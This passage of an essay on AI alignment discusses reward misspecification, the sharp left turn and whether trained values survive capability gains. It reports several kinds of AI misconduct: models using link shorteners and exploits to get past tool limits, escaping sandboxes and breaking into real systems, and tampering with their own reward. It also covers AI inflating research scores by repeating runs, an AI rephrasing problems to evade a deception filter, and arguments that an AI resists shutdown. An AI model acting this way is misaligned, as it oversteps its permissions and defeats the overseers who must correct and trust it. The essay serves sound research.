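Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested the mechanism in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using agents far simpler than current language models. The four simulated tasks were controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient, and playing the video game Riverraid. For each task, they defined a true reward and one or more plausible but faulty proxies, then trained agents on the proxies. They made the agents more capable by enlarging the network, training for longer, giving finer control over actions, or reducing noise in their observations.

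The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward than the weaker ones. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars that had to join a highway from a ramp. The true reward depended on everyone's travel time, while the proxy depended on average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars into the traffic. Larger networks learned to keep their cars still so that the cars already on the highway could drive fast. This raised the average speed but left the people behind the stationary cars waiting. The behavior changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size, and true reward fell sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have predicted further improvement.

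Finer control lets an agent carry out more actions, and a larger network lets it find more plans, so these experiments vary the agent's options in two ways while the proxy stays fixed. They are still a hard case for the agent, because the researchers chose proxies they knew to be faulty and the agents had no other training in how to behave.

Later work with language models shows that exploiting a faulty score can change a model's values as well as reveal them. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned, which nobody had trained it to do. In such a case, a new option exposes a gap in the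 training, and rewarding the model for taking that option widens the gap.

### Going round a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Claude reached data that a website had placed behind an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. In other cases, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and considers them significantly less severe than the security incidents it had reported over the summer.

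New options must partly explain at least some of these cases. A model that didn't think of link shorteners would have reported that it could not fetch the page, and graders would have seen the same polite failure as in the locked-data example. Skill explains less about the form, because submitting it takes little ability. The model had that option because its tools gave it a live connection to the website.

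Having more options cannot by itself explain why Claude took them, though. Researchers could test whether its values had changed by offering the same workaround to an older model that would not have found it unaided. If the older model also takes it, the values were the same and only the option is new. If it refuses, later training has made the newer model less scrupulous.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that kept the situation fixed and changed the training, roughly the reverse of widening a model's choice of actions while keeping its values fixed. Researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated security tasks, the model then broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computer it was supposed to stay in, and attacked other simulated systems. It was also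 willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model misbehaved less in the same simulations, which suggests that the training changed its values. The experiment concentrated flaws that are normally diluted, and Anthropic doesn't regard cheating in training as the only cause of misaligned conduct, but such flaws are common enough to matter. When Anthropic froze its production environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

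The summer incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July show both factors. A misconfigured test environment left the internet open to Claude models that had been told they had no access, and they broke into real computer systems while trying to solve a security exercise. The open connection gave them that option. Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that the models may have reasoned their way into believing that everything was still simulated, and that they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September Anthropic reported that when it edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. That behavior is hard to explain as a factual mistake. But the models never strayed from the exercise they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop it, so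 this was not a treacherous turn.

Two of the rules Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow fit this diagnosis. Testers should check that a task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to complete it. They should also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". Unlike a description, an instruction still applies once the model finds a way past the limit.

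## How new knowledge and autonomous learning change a model's own situation

An instruction not to access the internet restrains a model only if the model recognises that it is accessing the internet. Every value depends on concepts in this way. A rule about permission depends on some notion of who owns a file, and a rule about harm on some notion of who can be hurt. When a model learns something new, its concepts can change, and the same value may then apply to different things or stop applying. This can happen even if the model gains no new options, because a new understanding can reverse its choice between two actions it could already take.

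### Goals written in outdated concepts

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the extreme case, which it calls an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains and how the world behaves. A crisis occurs when the agent adopts a better model in which its goal is no longer well defined. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description at all. It has to work out what its goal now means before it can plan anything.

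Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own perceptions, which still apply however its theory of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the region's temperature, not the thermometer's reading. An agent whose goal was only a certain reading might tamper with the thermometer.

He proposes translating the goal instead. For each state s′ in the new theory, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state s. If U₀ is the old goal, the value of the new state is

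U₁(s′) = Σₛ φ(s | s′) · U₀(s).

A second map runs in the other direction. A computer searches for the pair of maps that make each theory's predictions best match the other's, both about where an action leads and what the agent will see there.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map between the old and new corridors matches the ends and the cells next to them, and splits the new middle cell about evenly between old cells 2 and 3. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

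The same map gives a less comfortable answer for a goal that de Blanc did not consider, which is to stand in old cell 2:

| Old goal | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent will now go to new cell 2. That is correct if its programmers wanted it one step from the left end, but if they wanted it two steps from the right end, it should go to the middle cell. Both descriptions matched the same cell in the four-cell corridor, so no test there could have shown which one the agent was following.

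De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large ontologies. A language model has no explicit list of states and no written goal, so it would not face an ontological crisis in his strict sense. It can still face the same ambiguity. Suppose an assistant learns in value training to share a file only with its owner's permission, and in every graded episode the owner is the person who created the file. Later it learns enough about privacy to see that the customers described in a file also have a claim on it. Value training may have included thousands of episodes about permission without a graded choice between these two readings of "owner".

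### Problem-solving that goes round an aversion

A value can also fail to apply because the model describes its situation in different terms, even if the concept behind the value has not changed. Nate Soares makes this argument in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) against the idea that developers could simply train an AI not to deceive.

In one story, an AI sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Training has left it with a mechanism that stops any thought it recognises as a step towards deception. The operators inspect unusually long instructions, which causes delays that the AI has reason to avoid. It can't consider how to escape inspection, because the mechanism stops that thought. But training has often rewarded it for noticing that it is stuck and trying another approach. It restates the problem in an abstract form that the mechanism has never had to respond to, solves it like any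 other puzzle, and translates the answer back into action. The result avoids the inspection, although no single step looked deceptive.

Soares argues that the trouble comes from the AI's situation rather than its thoughts. Deceiving the operators would in fact serve the AI's objective, and a general problem-solver is good at finding and using such facts. Developers can train away particular thoughts with little loss of ability, but training away the habit of looking at a problem from another angle would severely limit what the AI can do. A less able AI may therefore seem easy to make honest because it can't yet combine its skills to discover and exploit the fact that deception would help it.

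Soares calls the story fanciful and does not claim that the problem is insoluble. Developers could build an AI whose goals would not be served by deception, or they could understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless patterns combine harmfully. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, asked why a blocked AI would find such an abstract detour before a more mundane one. He also thought that most people who want honest AI hope to train it to report its internal workings, not merely to penalise deception. Soares agreed that the question was fair but replied that shallow training in honest reporting would fail in a similar way.

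The story assumes that training suppressed certain thoughts but left the motive for deception in place, much as the programmers in Arbital's fable blocked the tickling but left the drive for smiles. An AI that wanted its operators to know what it was doing would have no reason to find an indirect way to deceive them. The argument therefore counts against value training that produces only aversions to particular thoughts, but it doesn't show that all value training is limited in this way.

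### Generation, selection and accumulation

Soares's AI recombines skills it already has, while Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, considers an AI that keeps adding to its own knowledge. He divides such learning into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and open-ended accumulation, in which new ideas build on earlier successes. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data.

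Selection can use outside evidence. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess with a built-in simulator that showed who had won each game. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, provides an equally reliable test for formal mathematics. Law, military strategy and running a business have no such test. People make progress there partly through what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together, which improves with use. He considers discernment more important than the amount of data available, because a researcher needs a theory to know which experiment is worth running.

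An AI with all three ingredients could go far beyond human knowledge, and each discovery would give it new concepts and options. Byrnes calls the result a self-generated distribution shift. Similarly, a species that digs holes may slowly transform the soil of its own habitat, whereas a change in climate comes from outside.

This kind of growth can happen without larger networks or AI systems that design their successors. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes points out that people have basically the same brains as they had 100,000 years ago, when they were making stone tools, but have since invented nuclear weapons. An AI's capability distance could likewise increase for as long as the AI runs, even if its developers never train it again.

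### The story of Ev

Byrnes tells a story about a designer instead of comparing AI training to evolution, because he thinks the two work too differently for us to learn much from the comparison. Writers on AI risk often make that comparison, pointing out that evolution selected people for reproducing and produced people who use contraception.

Ev is a demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to have high inclusive genetic fitness, which roughly means passing on as many copies of their genes as possible, through children and other relatives. She doesn't manage to make them want this explicitly, but she gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, including an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it until it works, then leaves and doesn't come back until 2025.

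The drives still operate, since people still like sweet food. But some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the details of a tattoo, which Ev could not have foreseen. People also alter the parts of her design they dislike, taking Ozempic to reduce their hunger and hormones to prevent pregnancy. They have invented ice cream, video games and fentanyl, which act on their drives more directly than anything in the test environment did. Byrnes thinks cultures tend to drift in this direction as their technology improves, although an individual may not want to try cocaine.

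People's lack of a desire for genetic fitness did little harm at first because, in the test environment, those who ate when hungry and enjoyed sex had children anyway. It mattered more as people gained the power to reshape their surroundings.

People disagree about whether Ev should be disappointed. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace take a more cheerful view, on the grounds that people have not gone extinct, mostly still want children, and may one day colonise the universe. Byrnes replies that the answer depends on which goal we give Ev, who is a fictional character. If people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, an Ev who cared about heredity in general would not mind, but an Ev who cared about DNA itself would be horrified. As in de Blanc's corridor, the two goals would have led to the same design as long as DNA was the only option.

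Byrnes concludes only that Ev would be surprised, and that AI developers may be too. Ev would be so surprised largely because she was absent, whereas developers can test an AI in a sandbox, examine its network and watch it while it works. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a difference, although he doubts that it will keep up with the AI. He expects less from tests before release, because he still can't predict what humanity will eventually do, even though he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind.

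### What 2026 has overtaken

Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models did not have the full loop to any significant degree. They could judge ideas, but outside training they could accumulate what they learned only within a context window, the limited text a model can take into account at once. He also wrote that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture.

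The remark about conjectures is out of date. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day, according to Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, another famous question in mathematics, in September.

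These results don't settle whether AI has the discernment that Byrnes had in mind. He already accepted that AI could learn open-endedly in formal mathematics, where Lean can check proofs perfectly. He was impressed that people had built mathematics without such a checker. But the Riemann proof makes it harder to assume that people will understand each new discovery and adjust their instructions accordingly. Alberto Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge himself called it unreadable.

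Models have also become better at learning from experience. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* found little evidence that models improved from repeatedly playing Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. Benjamin Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 have since become the first models to improve substantially over ten games. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which measures learning during very long tasks, estimates that agents' learning speed doubles roughly every three months.

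A model can also make lasting changes to its own network. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion parameters that examined its own graded answers, diagnosed a failure and edited the parameters responsible. Its accuracy on problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 points, without any training algorithm. The claim that a model's insights must disappear with its context is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, though ten board games or a successful edit are still far less than centuries of science.

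### What remains unsettled

Nobody has yet shown that an AI can run the whole loop by itself in a field without a reliable judge. The closest test is in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a training method, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After a correction for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models, whose training data probably described the human method, also fell short of it.

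The models went wrong partly in how they selected results. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. An AI that treated such results as discoveries would accumulate false findings. It is unclear whether the models were cheating or confused. Owen and Bye tested only one research problem.

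Their result fits the pattern in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), which contrasts progress on tasks whose answers are easy to verify with the rest of AI research. That pattern may not hold for long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are both improving and becoming harder to measure. But designing better AI is only one use of autonomous learning, and an agent could transform its own situation by learning about a company or a market without inventing a training method.

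### When does knowledge make a value more accurate?

An AI that can learn without limit won't necessarily change its values, but experiments with agents that store and reuse their experience give some reason for concern. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated household stored experience only from harmless tasks. Every 20 steps, the researchers measured how often attempts to elicit unsafe behaviour succeeded. The rate rose sharply at first and never returned to its starting level, and safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent whose safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. Other agents in that study learned shortcuts that had accompanied past success. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) interprets this kind of decline as a shift from the constraints instilled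 by training to whatever the environment rewards.

These agents may have changed without acquiring any new concepts. An agent whose memory is full of completed tasks may just be more inclined to complete the next one. Its memories are also part of its input, so the input distance grew as well, and deleting them might restore its earlier conduct. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents before and after such updates, with no attacker involved. Adding an agent that keeps the facts it has learned but loses its record of what succeeded would separate the effect of knowing more about the world from the effect of knowing which actions succeed.

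When an agent values something outside itself, learning more about that thing often helps the agent act on the value. Doctors who blamed infections on bad air wanted their patients to recover, and once they accepted that germs were responsible, they washed their hands for the same reason. An assistant that doesn't want to destroy a customer's data will stop deleting a folder called "temp" when it learns that the folder holds the only copy of that data.

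The story of Ev allows both outcomes. People who learn about nutrition can use it to make better ice cream or to eat less sugar, depending on whether they want sweetness itself or the health that sweetness once indicated. A reader of Byrnes's post argued that human drives generalise poorly because they respond to simple sensations, and that goals formulated in concepts should generalise much further. Language models learn many human concepts from text, which is a point in their favour, but it matters which concept value training attaches to their conduct. Learning more about customers will help a model that has learned to protect their interests, whereas a model that has learned to win graders' approval will get better at that as it learns more about graders. The two models may be indistinguishable for as long as graders notice every mistake.

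More knowledge also can't settle every question about what a value covers. The assistant that learned to ask a file's owner for permission may know all the relevant facts about the file's creator and the customers described in it, and still have no reason to treat one rather than the other as the "owner". It would need to have learned why permission mattered, or it would have to ask. Researchers could test this by training a model on cases where the two readings of "owner" coincide, teaching it the facts that separate them, and then observing which reading it adopts and whether it checks with anyone before sharing the file.

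## The sharp left turn argument, premise by premise

No fact about a file shows which meaning of "owner" an assistant's developers intended. A well-known argument for pessimism about AI extends this gap between facts and values to everything developers try to train into a model. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set it out in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AI at least as broadly able as people) will kill everyone. Its central result is that "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." In a post the same year, his colleague Soares called the stage when this happens the sharp left turn.

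Soares illustrates the argument with an invented team, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The staff teach it to follow objectives written in English, let certain characters remove it from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The training goes well, and they conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities spread to fields far outside its training. It had also learned not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. That lesson carries over because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but its willingness to let operators shut it down does not. It starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives the operators where that helps.

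The two texts support this reconstruction:

1. At some point, an AI's abilities will generalise far beyond its training.
2. They will do so because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think effectively.
3. The world corrects an AI's false beliefs and failed plans, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal.
4. The restraints that developers train in, such as accepting shutdown, conflict with what effective pursuit of almost any goal requires.
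5. Therefore, restraints that held before abilities generalised will fail afterwards.

In this argument, failed restraints lead to catastrophe only if people also miss the change or notice it too late to repair anything.

### Large, simultaneous and sudden gains

The weakest version of the claim about abilities is that some AI will perform well in fields for which nobody specifically trained it. Yudkowsky argues that developers can't limit an ability to whichever cases they choose. For example, nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. He also thinks the most valuable tasks require wide generalisation. A laboratory can't let an AI fail at nanotechnology a million times, so an AI that succeeds at it must have learned how to do so elsewhere. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 gives this weak claim some support, because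 no training data contained a proof, although models are trained heavily on mathematics.

The argument is more alarming if abilities in different fields generalise at the same time, and even more so if they do so in a single jump. But the claim that gains will be large doesn't imply that they will be simultaneous or sudden.

Simultaneous gains matter because they could make many restraints fail together. Yudkowsky points out that farming did not immediately break the link between human behaviour and reproduction. Contraception and much other technology arrived later in one short burst, and many of the conditions that had maintained the link disappeared at once. He also guesses that an AI's deliberate effort to look more aligned than it is will appear about halfway through the order in which problems arise. If so, around half of the problems will first arise in an AI that may already be hiding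 them.

An AI's performance on a task can rise suddenly even when the underlying skills improve smoothly. Suppose a task requires ten independent skills, and an AI has nine of them at 95% reliability and the last at 5%. It completes the task about 3% of the time. If only the last skill improves, to 95%, the rate rises to about 60%. If many tasks depend on the same missing skill, they all become feasible together. An AI's understanding of its own situation, including how its training works, may be such a skill, because the AI could use it in almost any plan.

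Soares, like Byrnes, doesn't think that an AI must redesign itself for any of this to happen.

Large but gradual gains would leave developers time to notice and fix failing restraints. A reader of Byrnes's post argued that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that work on one will probably work on the next. Taken literally, 25 such steps multiply capability almost elevenfold, so developers may learn little about the last model from the first one's training, but they would have had 25 opportunities to check. Byrnes replied that by a sharp left turn he means the start of open-ended autonomous learning, which is separate from scaling up models. He expects this to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and cynically expects people to waste the time.

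### What evolution can show

Soares and Yudkowsky support several of the premises with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes whose genes spread, but those apes couldn't reason about genetic fitness, so they ate because they were hungry. Their human descendants can reason about it, and they still don't eat or have sex for its sake. Human abilities generalised far enough for people to fly to the Moon without generations of selection among rocket engineers, but the match between human behaviour and genetic fitness didn't generalise, as the invention of condoms shows.

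Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) attributes the human leap to a peculiarity of evolution. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. What other animals learn is lost when they die, but culture allowed humans to pass on some of what they learned. Even if they passed on only one part in 10,000, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

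AI developers already use most of their computing power to train one large network, so they have no comparable wasted learning to put to use. Pope argues that to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, developers would have to build a learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than went into designing it, and leave it unsupervised.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, considers these conditions much stricter than necessary. In his view, the learner only has to be better at the relevant kind of optimisation, and supervision can be present but ineffective. He also imagines a history in which human abilities grew slowly over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argues that this history would surely reassure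 us about AI, so the actual one must be at least somewhat worrying.

Pope answered in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that general features of optimisation cause sharp left turns, in AI as well as in evolution, and let E be the human case. Then

odds of G after E = odds of G before E × P(E | G) / P(E | not G).

Both sides can accept that P(E | G) is close to 1. Pope thinks P(E | not G) is also close to 1, because evolution's wastefulness would have produced the leap anyway, so the human example is almost no evidence for G. He takes Soares to be assuming a value near 0. Someone who gives G a 20% probability should raise it to about 24% if P(E | not G) is 0.8, but to about 71% if it is 0.1. Mowshowitz is right that the human case is some evidence unless the two probabilities are equal, but Pope can still be right that it is very weak evidence.

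Nobody knows early human history well enough to settle this probability. Other animals also pass on information through imitation, teaching and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. If these channels always existed, it is strange that evolution did not produce such a large gain from them earlier. Perhaps the decisive event was the start of culture itself, a second evolutionary process that ran on brains, rather than a greater capacity to transmit knowledge. Imitation and dams carry far less information than speech, so Pope's explanation may be correct, but it isn't secure enough to justify a probability of almost 1.

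Pope also disputes that evolution "trained" people in one environment and "deployed" them in another. A modern child's brain learns from the beginning in a world with ice cream and contraception, so he regards people today as a new training run. Mowshowitz accepts this description but is not reassured, because AI developers also keep training new systems with new data and methods. The distinction limits what evolution can show about a single AI that becomes more capable without further training. Evolution is more like a developer training a stronger successor and hoping it will turn out like the earlier model.

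### Did human values come apart from fitness?

Some critics reject the description of humans as an alignment failure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell judges evolution by its results and estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. He adds that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier intelligent species, and we don't. Contraception is also at least 5,000 years old, so its invention was not a recent change.

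A reader objected that selection favours a gene's share of the population, not the population's size. A gene that helped its carriers slightly while harming the whole species would spread even if the species then died out. Cannell replied that this doesn't matter, since humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace uses a broader criterion. She argues that selection favours whatever continues to exist, and that humanity has a decent chance of spreading across galaxies. One response to her post was that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so developers who saw an AI survive and expand would learn little about whether it still had the goal they intended.

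Kaj Sotala objects, in Byrnes's summary, that evolution gave people particular drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, and that people still have them. Soares could accept this. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he separates the claim that people don't literally maximise genetic fitness from the more controversial claim that an AI which valued goodness the way people value fitness would produce a bad future. For the first claim, he asks whether you would agree to die if your atoms then went into a machine that spread your genes as effectively as possible, and hardly anyone would agree to that.

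He supports the second claim by arguing that strong optimisation exaggerates mismatches. The earlier calculations on Goodhart's law showed that this depends on the available options. A mismatch can remain harmless if it never gives a disastrous option a high rank.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) argues that the comparison with evolution is redundant because researchers can now directly observe how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs. Similarly, nobody should estimate the toll of the war in Ukraine from the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties when figures from that war are available. The essay adds that AI training adjusts the network itself, whereas evolution shapes a genome, which can hardly specify an abstract goal for an adult who might grow up anywhere. According to the essay, evolution establishes only that a process which selects by some criterion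 can produce a mind with other goals.

That modest conclusion doesn't need evidence from evolution, since the agent that followed the wrong bot through the coloured spheres already showed it. A reader of the essay made the general point that good training scores don't show how a system achieves them. So the sharp left turn argument can drop the comparison with apes, but it then loses its only example of general intelligence arising from an optimisation process and depends more on the claims about feedback and restraint.

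### Feedback on beliefs and feedback on goals

Soares compares good thinking to a well that many kinds of training push an AI into. Games, proofs and business plans all reward accurate prediction and careful planning. He argues that nothing similar pushes the AI towards the goal its developers intended.

Suppose an assistant has learned a wrong rule about time zones and a habit of flattering customers. The wrong rule makes it miss meetings, so it has a reason to find and correct the mistake, whatever its goal is. The flattery causes no such failure, because customers leave happy, and an assistant whose goal is to make them happy has no reason to stop. As the assistant becomes more capable, it will get better at time zones and quite possibly at flattery too.

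The obvious objection is that training does correct conduct, because human disapproval is part of the world the AI has to deal with. Graders can mark down flattery, and the resulting update changes the network in the same way as a penalty for a wrong answer. If a deployed model loses a customer's data, the customer complains, and the developer can train the behaviour away.

This correction works only where someone sees the AI's behavior and judges it accurately. In the locked-data example, graders almost never saw the assistant decide whether to use the password. Yudkowsky adds that graders make systematic errors, and that a model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will also learn their errors. An AI can also earn a high rating by deceiving the grader. By contrast, a bridge designed on a false belief can fail whether or not an engineer is watching. The premise is too strong if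 it means that goals receive no correction, but they receive much less than beliefs do, and developers have to supply most of it deliberately.

The premise also explains only why a wrong goal would persist, not how a good one would go wrong. An AI that already cared about the right things would use its new abilities to serve them. The argument works only if the goal was wrong from the start or if the growth in ability changes it.

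A review of Soares's post, *Sharp Left Turn*, suggests how a network's goal could change during training. Early in reinforcement learning, the network may be a jumble of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goal. Further training favours a more coherent planner because it scores better. The planner stores its goal differently, and nothing in the score requires this to be the same goal the rules of thumb served. The reviewer has not worked on the problem and offers this as an intuition, without experimental support.

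The proposal is limited if developers keep grading conduct while abilities grow, because a planner whose goal leads to visibly worse conduct will score lower. The planner's goal can then differ only in cases that the grading doesn't cover. Developers who train conduct first and then reward only task success face a greater risk.

### Why restraints might give way

Yudkowsky calls willingness to accept correction "anti-natural" for an AI that plans towards outcomes, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Researchers at MIRI tried and failed to write a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept shutdown with teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give that answer throughout training, but it can also work out that 222 + 223 = 445,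 and a new problem that involves both sums will expose the contradiction.

How strongly an agent would resist shutdown depends on what it would lose. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to an agent, it would succeed 90% of the time without interruption, and operators have a 5% chance of shutting it down first. Preventing the shutdown then gains it 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. An aversion to interfering with the operators that outweighs 0.045 is enough to stop it, however clever it becomes. But an agent that wants as much of something as possible for as long as possible would lose the whole future if it were shut down, so an aversion of any ordinary size would be too weak.

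Even a strong aversion helps only if the agent recognises what counts as interference. The mechanism in *Deep Deceptiveness* had this weakness. A limited task can also outweigh a weak restraint. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude models broke into real systems for the sake of one security exercise.

MIRI's failure to find a formula is also limited evidence about neural networks, which have messy tendencies rather than a single consistent goal. Many officials pursue ambitious plans and still hand over power when they lose an election, even though no formula guarantees that they will. Soares would expect such tendencies to break down as an AI becomes more coherent, but that is a prediction about how minds develop and needs separate evidence.

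Pope offers some contrary evidence. He considered eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, such as new network designs, and expected no catastrophic interference between any pair. RLHF, for example, might need new settings for a new kind of network, but it would still work. He makes an exception for interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, because its methods depend on the network's structure. He recommends measuring the interference by picking one item from each list at random and checking whether one weakens the other.

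Mowshowitz grants that the result is slight evidence for optimism, since it could have been worse. But all of these advances produced systems of broadly similar ability, and the argument is that trouble will come at a much higher level.

### From distant fields to ordinary requests

Soares predicts failure when systems begin to work well "in domains really far beyond the environments of their training", domains that would allow them to reshape the world. An AI that designs new organisms is working in such a domain. As stated, the argument doesn't cover ordinary requests, such as one for a sales report.

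The argument also needs the premise that an AI which can think effectively in distant fields will think differently about familiar requests, in ways that affect whether its restraints hold. Yudkowsky comes close to this premise when he calls operating at a high level of intelligence "a drastic shift in distribution" in itself. He expects it to open up new external options and probably even more new internal ones.

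The condom example supports this extra premise better than the Moon landing does. Condoms gave people a new option in a very old situation, and sex, which had reliably led to children, stopped doing so. Someone who looked only for strange new environments would have missed this change.

For most requests to current models, though, the premise fails. A model that can prove difficult theorems doesn't need that ability to translate a birthday card. The premise holds only when the new ability is useful for the request and leads to a choice that value training hardly covered, as the login did for the website's running costs. Long tasks with tools will meet both conditions more often than short questions.

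Yudkowsky would not accept this restriction for an AI far more intelligent than people. He thinks such a system could probably gain influence just by producing outputs that people read. If so, even the birthday card would give it an opportunity. The extra premise therefore becomes more plausible as ability increases. At present it holds for some ordinary requests, which still need to be identified.

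### What would count as evidence

Soares deliberately has OpenMind's AI answer moral dilemmas correctly before everything goes wrong, because he considers good answers to moral questions almost no evidence about how hard alignment is. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that if we enhanced both animals' intelligence, the chimpanzees would be no more likely than the squirrels to give up their hunger and eat purely for genetic fitness. Knowing what people approve of is an ability, and it should improve along with other abilities whatever the AI is trying to achieve.

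This is reasonable for question-and-answer tests. If an AI with good values and an AI with bad ones would both answer correctly, the answers can't distinguish between them. But the reasoning doesn't automatically extend to conduct. When a model finds a password it could gain from using and believes nobody is watching, it is less likely to leave the password alone if its restraints are shallow.

Soares asks whether his view is unfalsifiable, and answers that he is stating in advance which results he won't count. He believes that most of the evidence that could have warned people is already available, so those who are sceptical now are likely to remain so until it is too late. He admits that this is an "inconvenient property" of his model. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could an AI that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but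 he can't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them. A superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him completely, but too late to be of use. Byrnes similarly holds that evidence from models before the turn can't settle what will happen after it.

Anyone who sets aside the good conduct of today's models because the turn has not happened yet must also set aside their bad conduct, including the break-ins and the cheating. This follows from the rules of probability, under which an observation can support a hypothesis only if its absence would have counted at least slightly against that hypothesis. The argument would then rest on theory and on the human case, which is why the dispute about evolution matters so much to its defenders.

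Separating gradual from sudden gains makes part of the argument testable. If restraints weaken steadily as ability grows, successive models given the same request should respect them less often once they can find a way around them, unless their developers have also improved the value training. Several generations without such a decline would be evidence against the gradual version, but very weak evidence against a sudden version with no stated threshold. Defenders of the sudden version could make it easier to test by naming an ability, before any model has it, at which they expect restraints to fail.

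## The case that values carry over as ability grows

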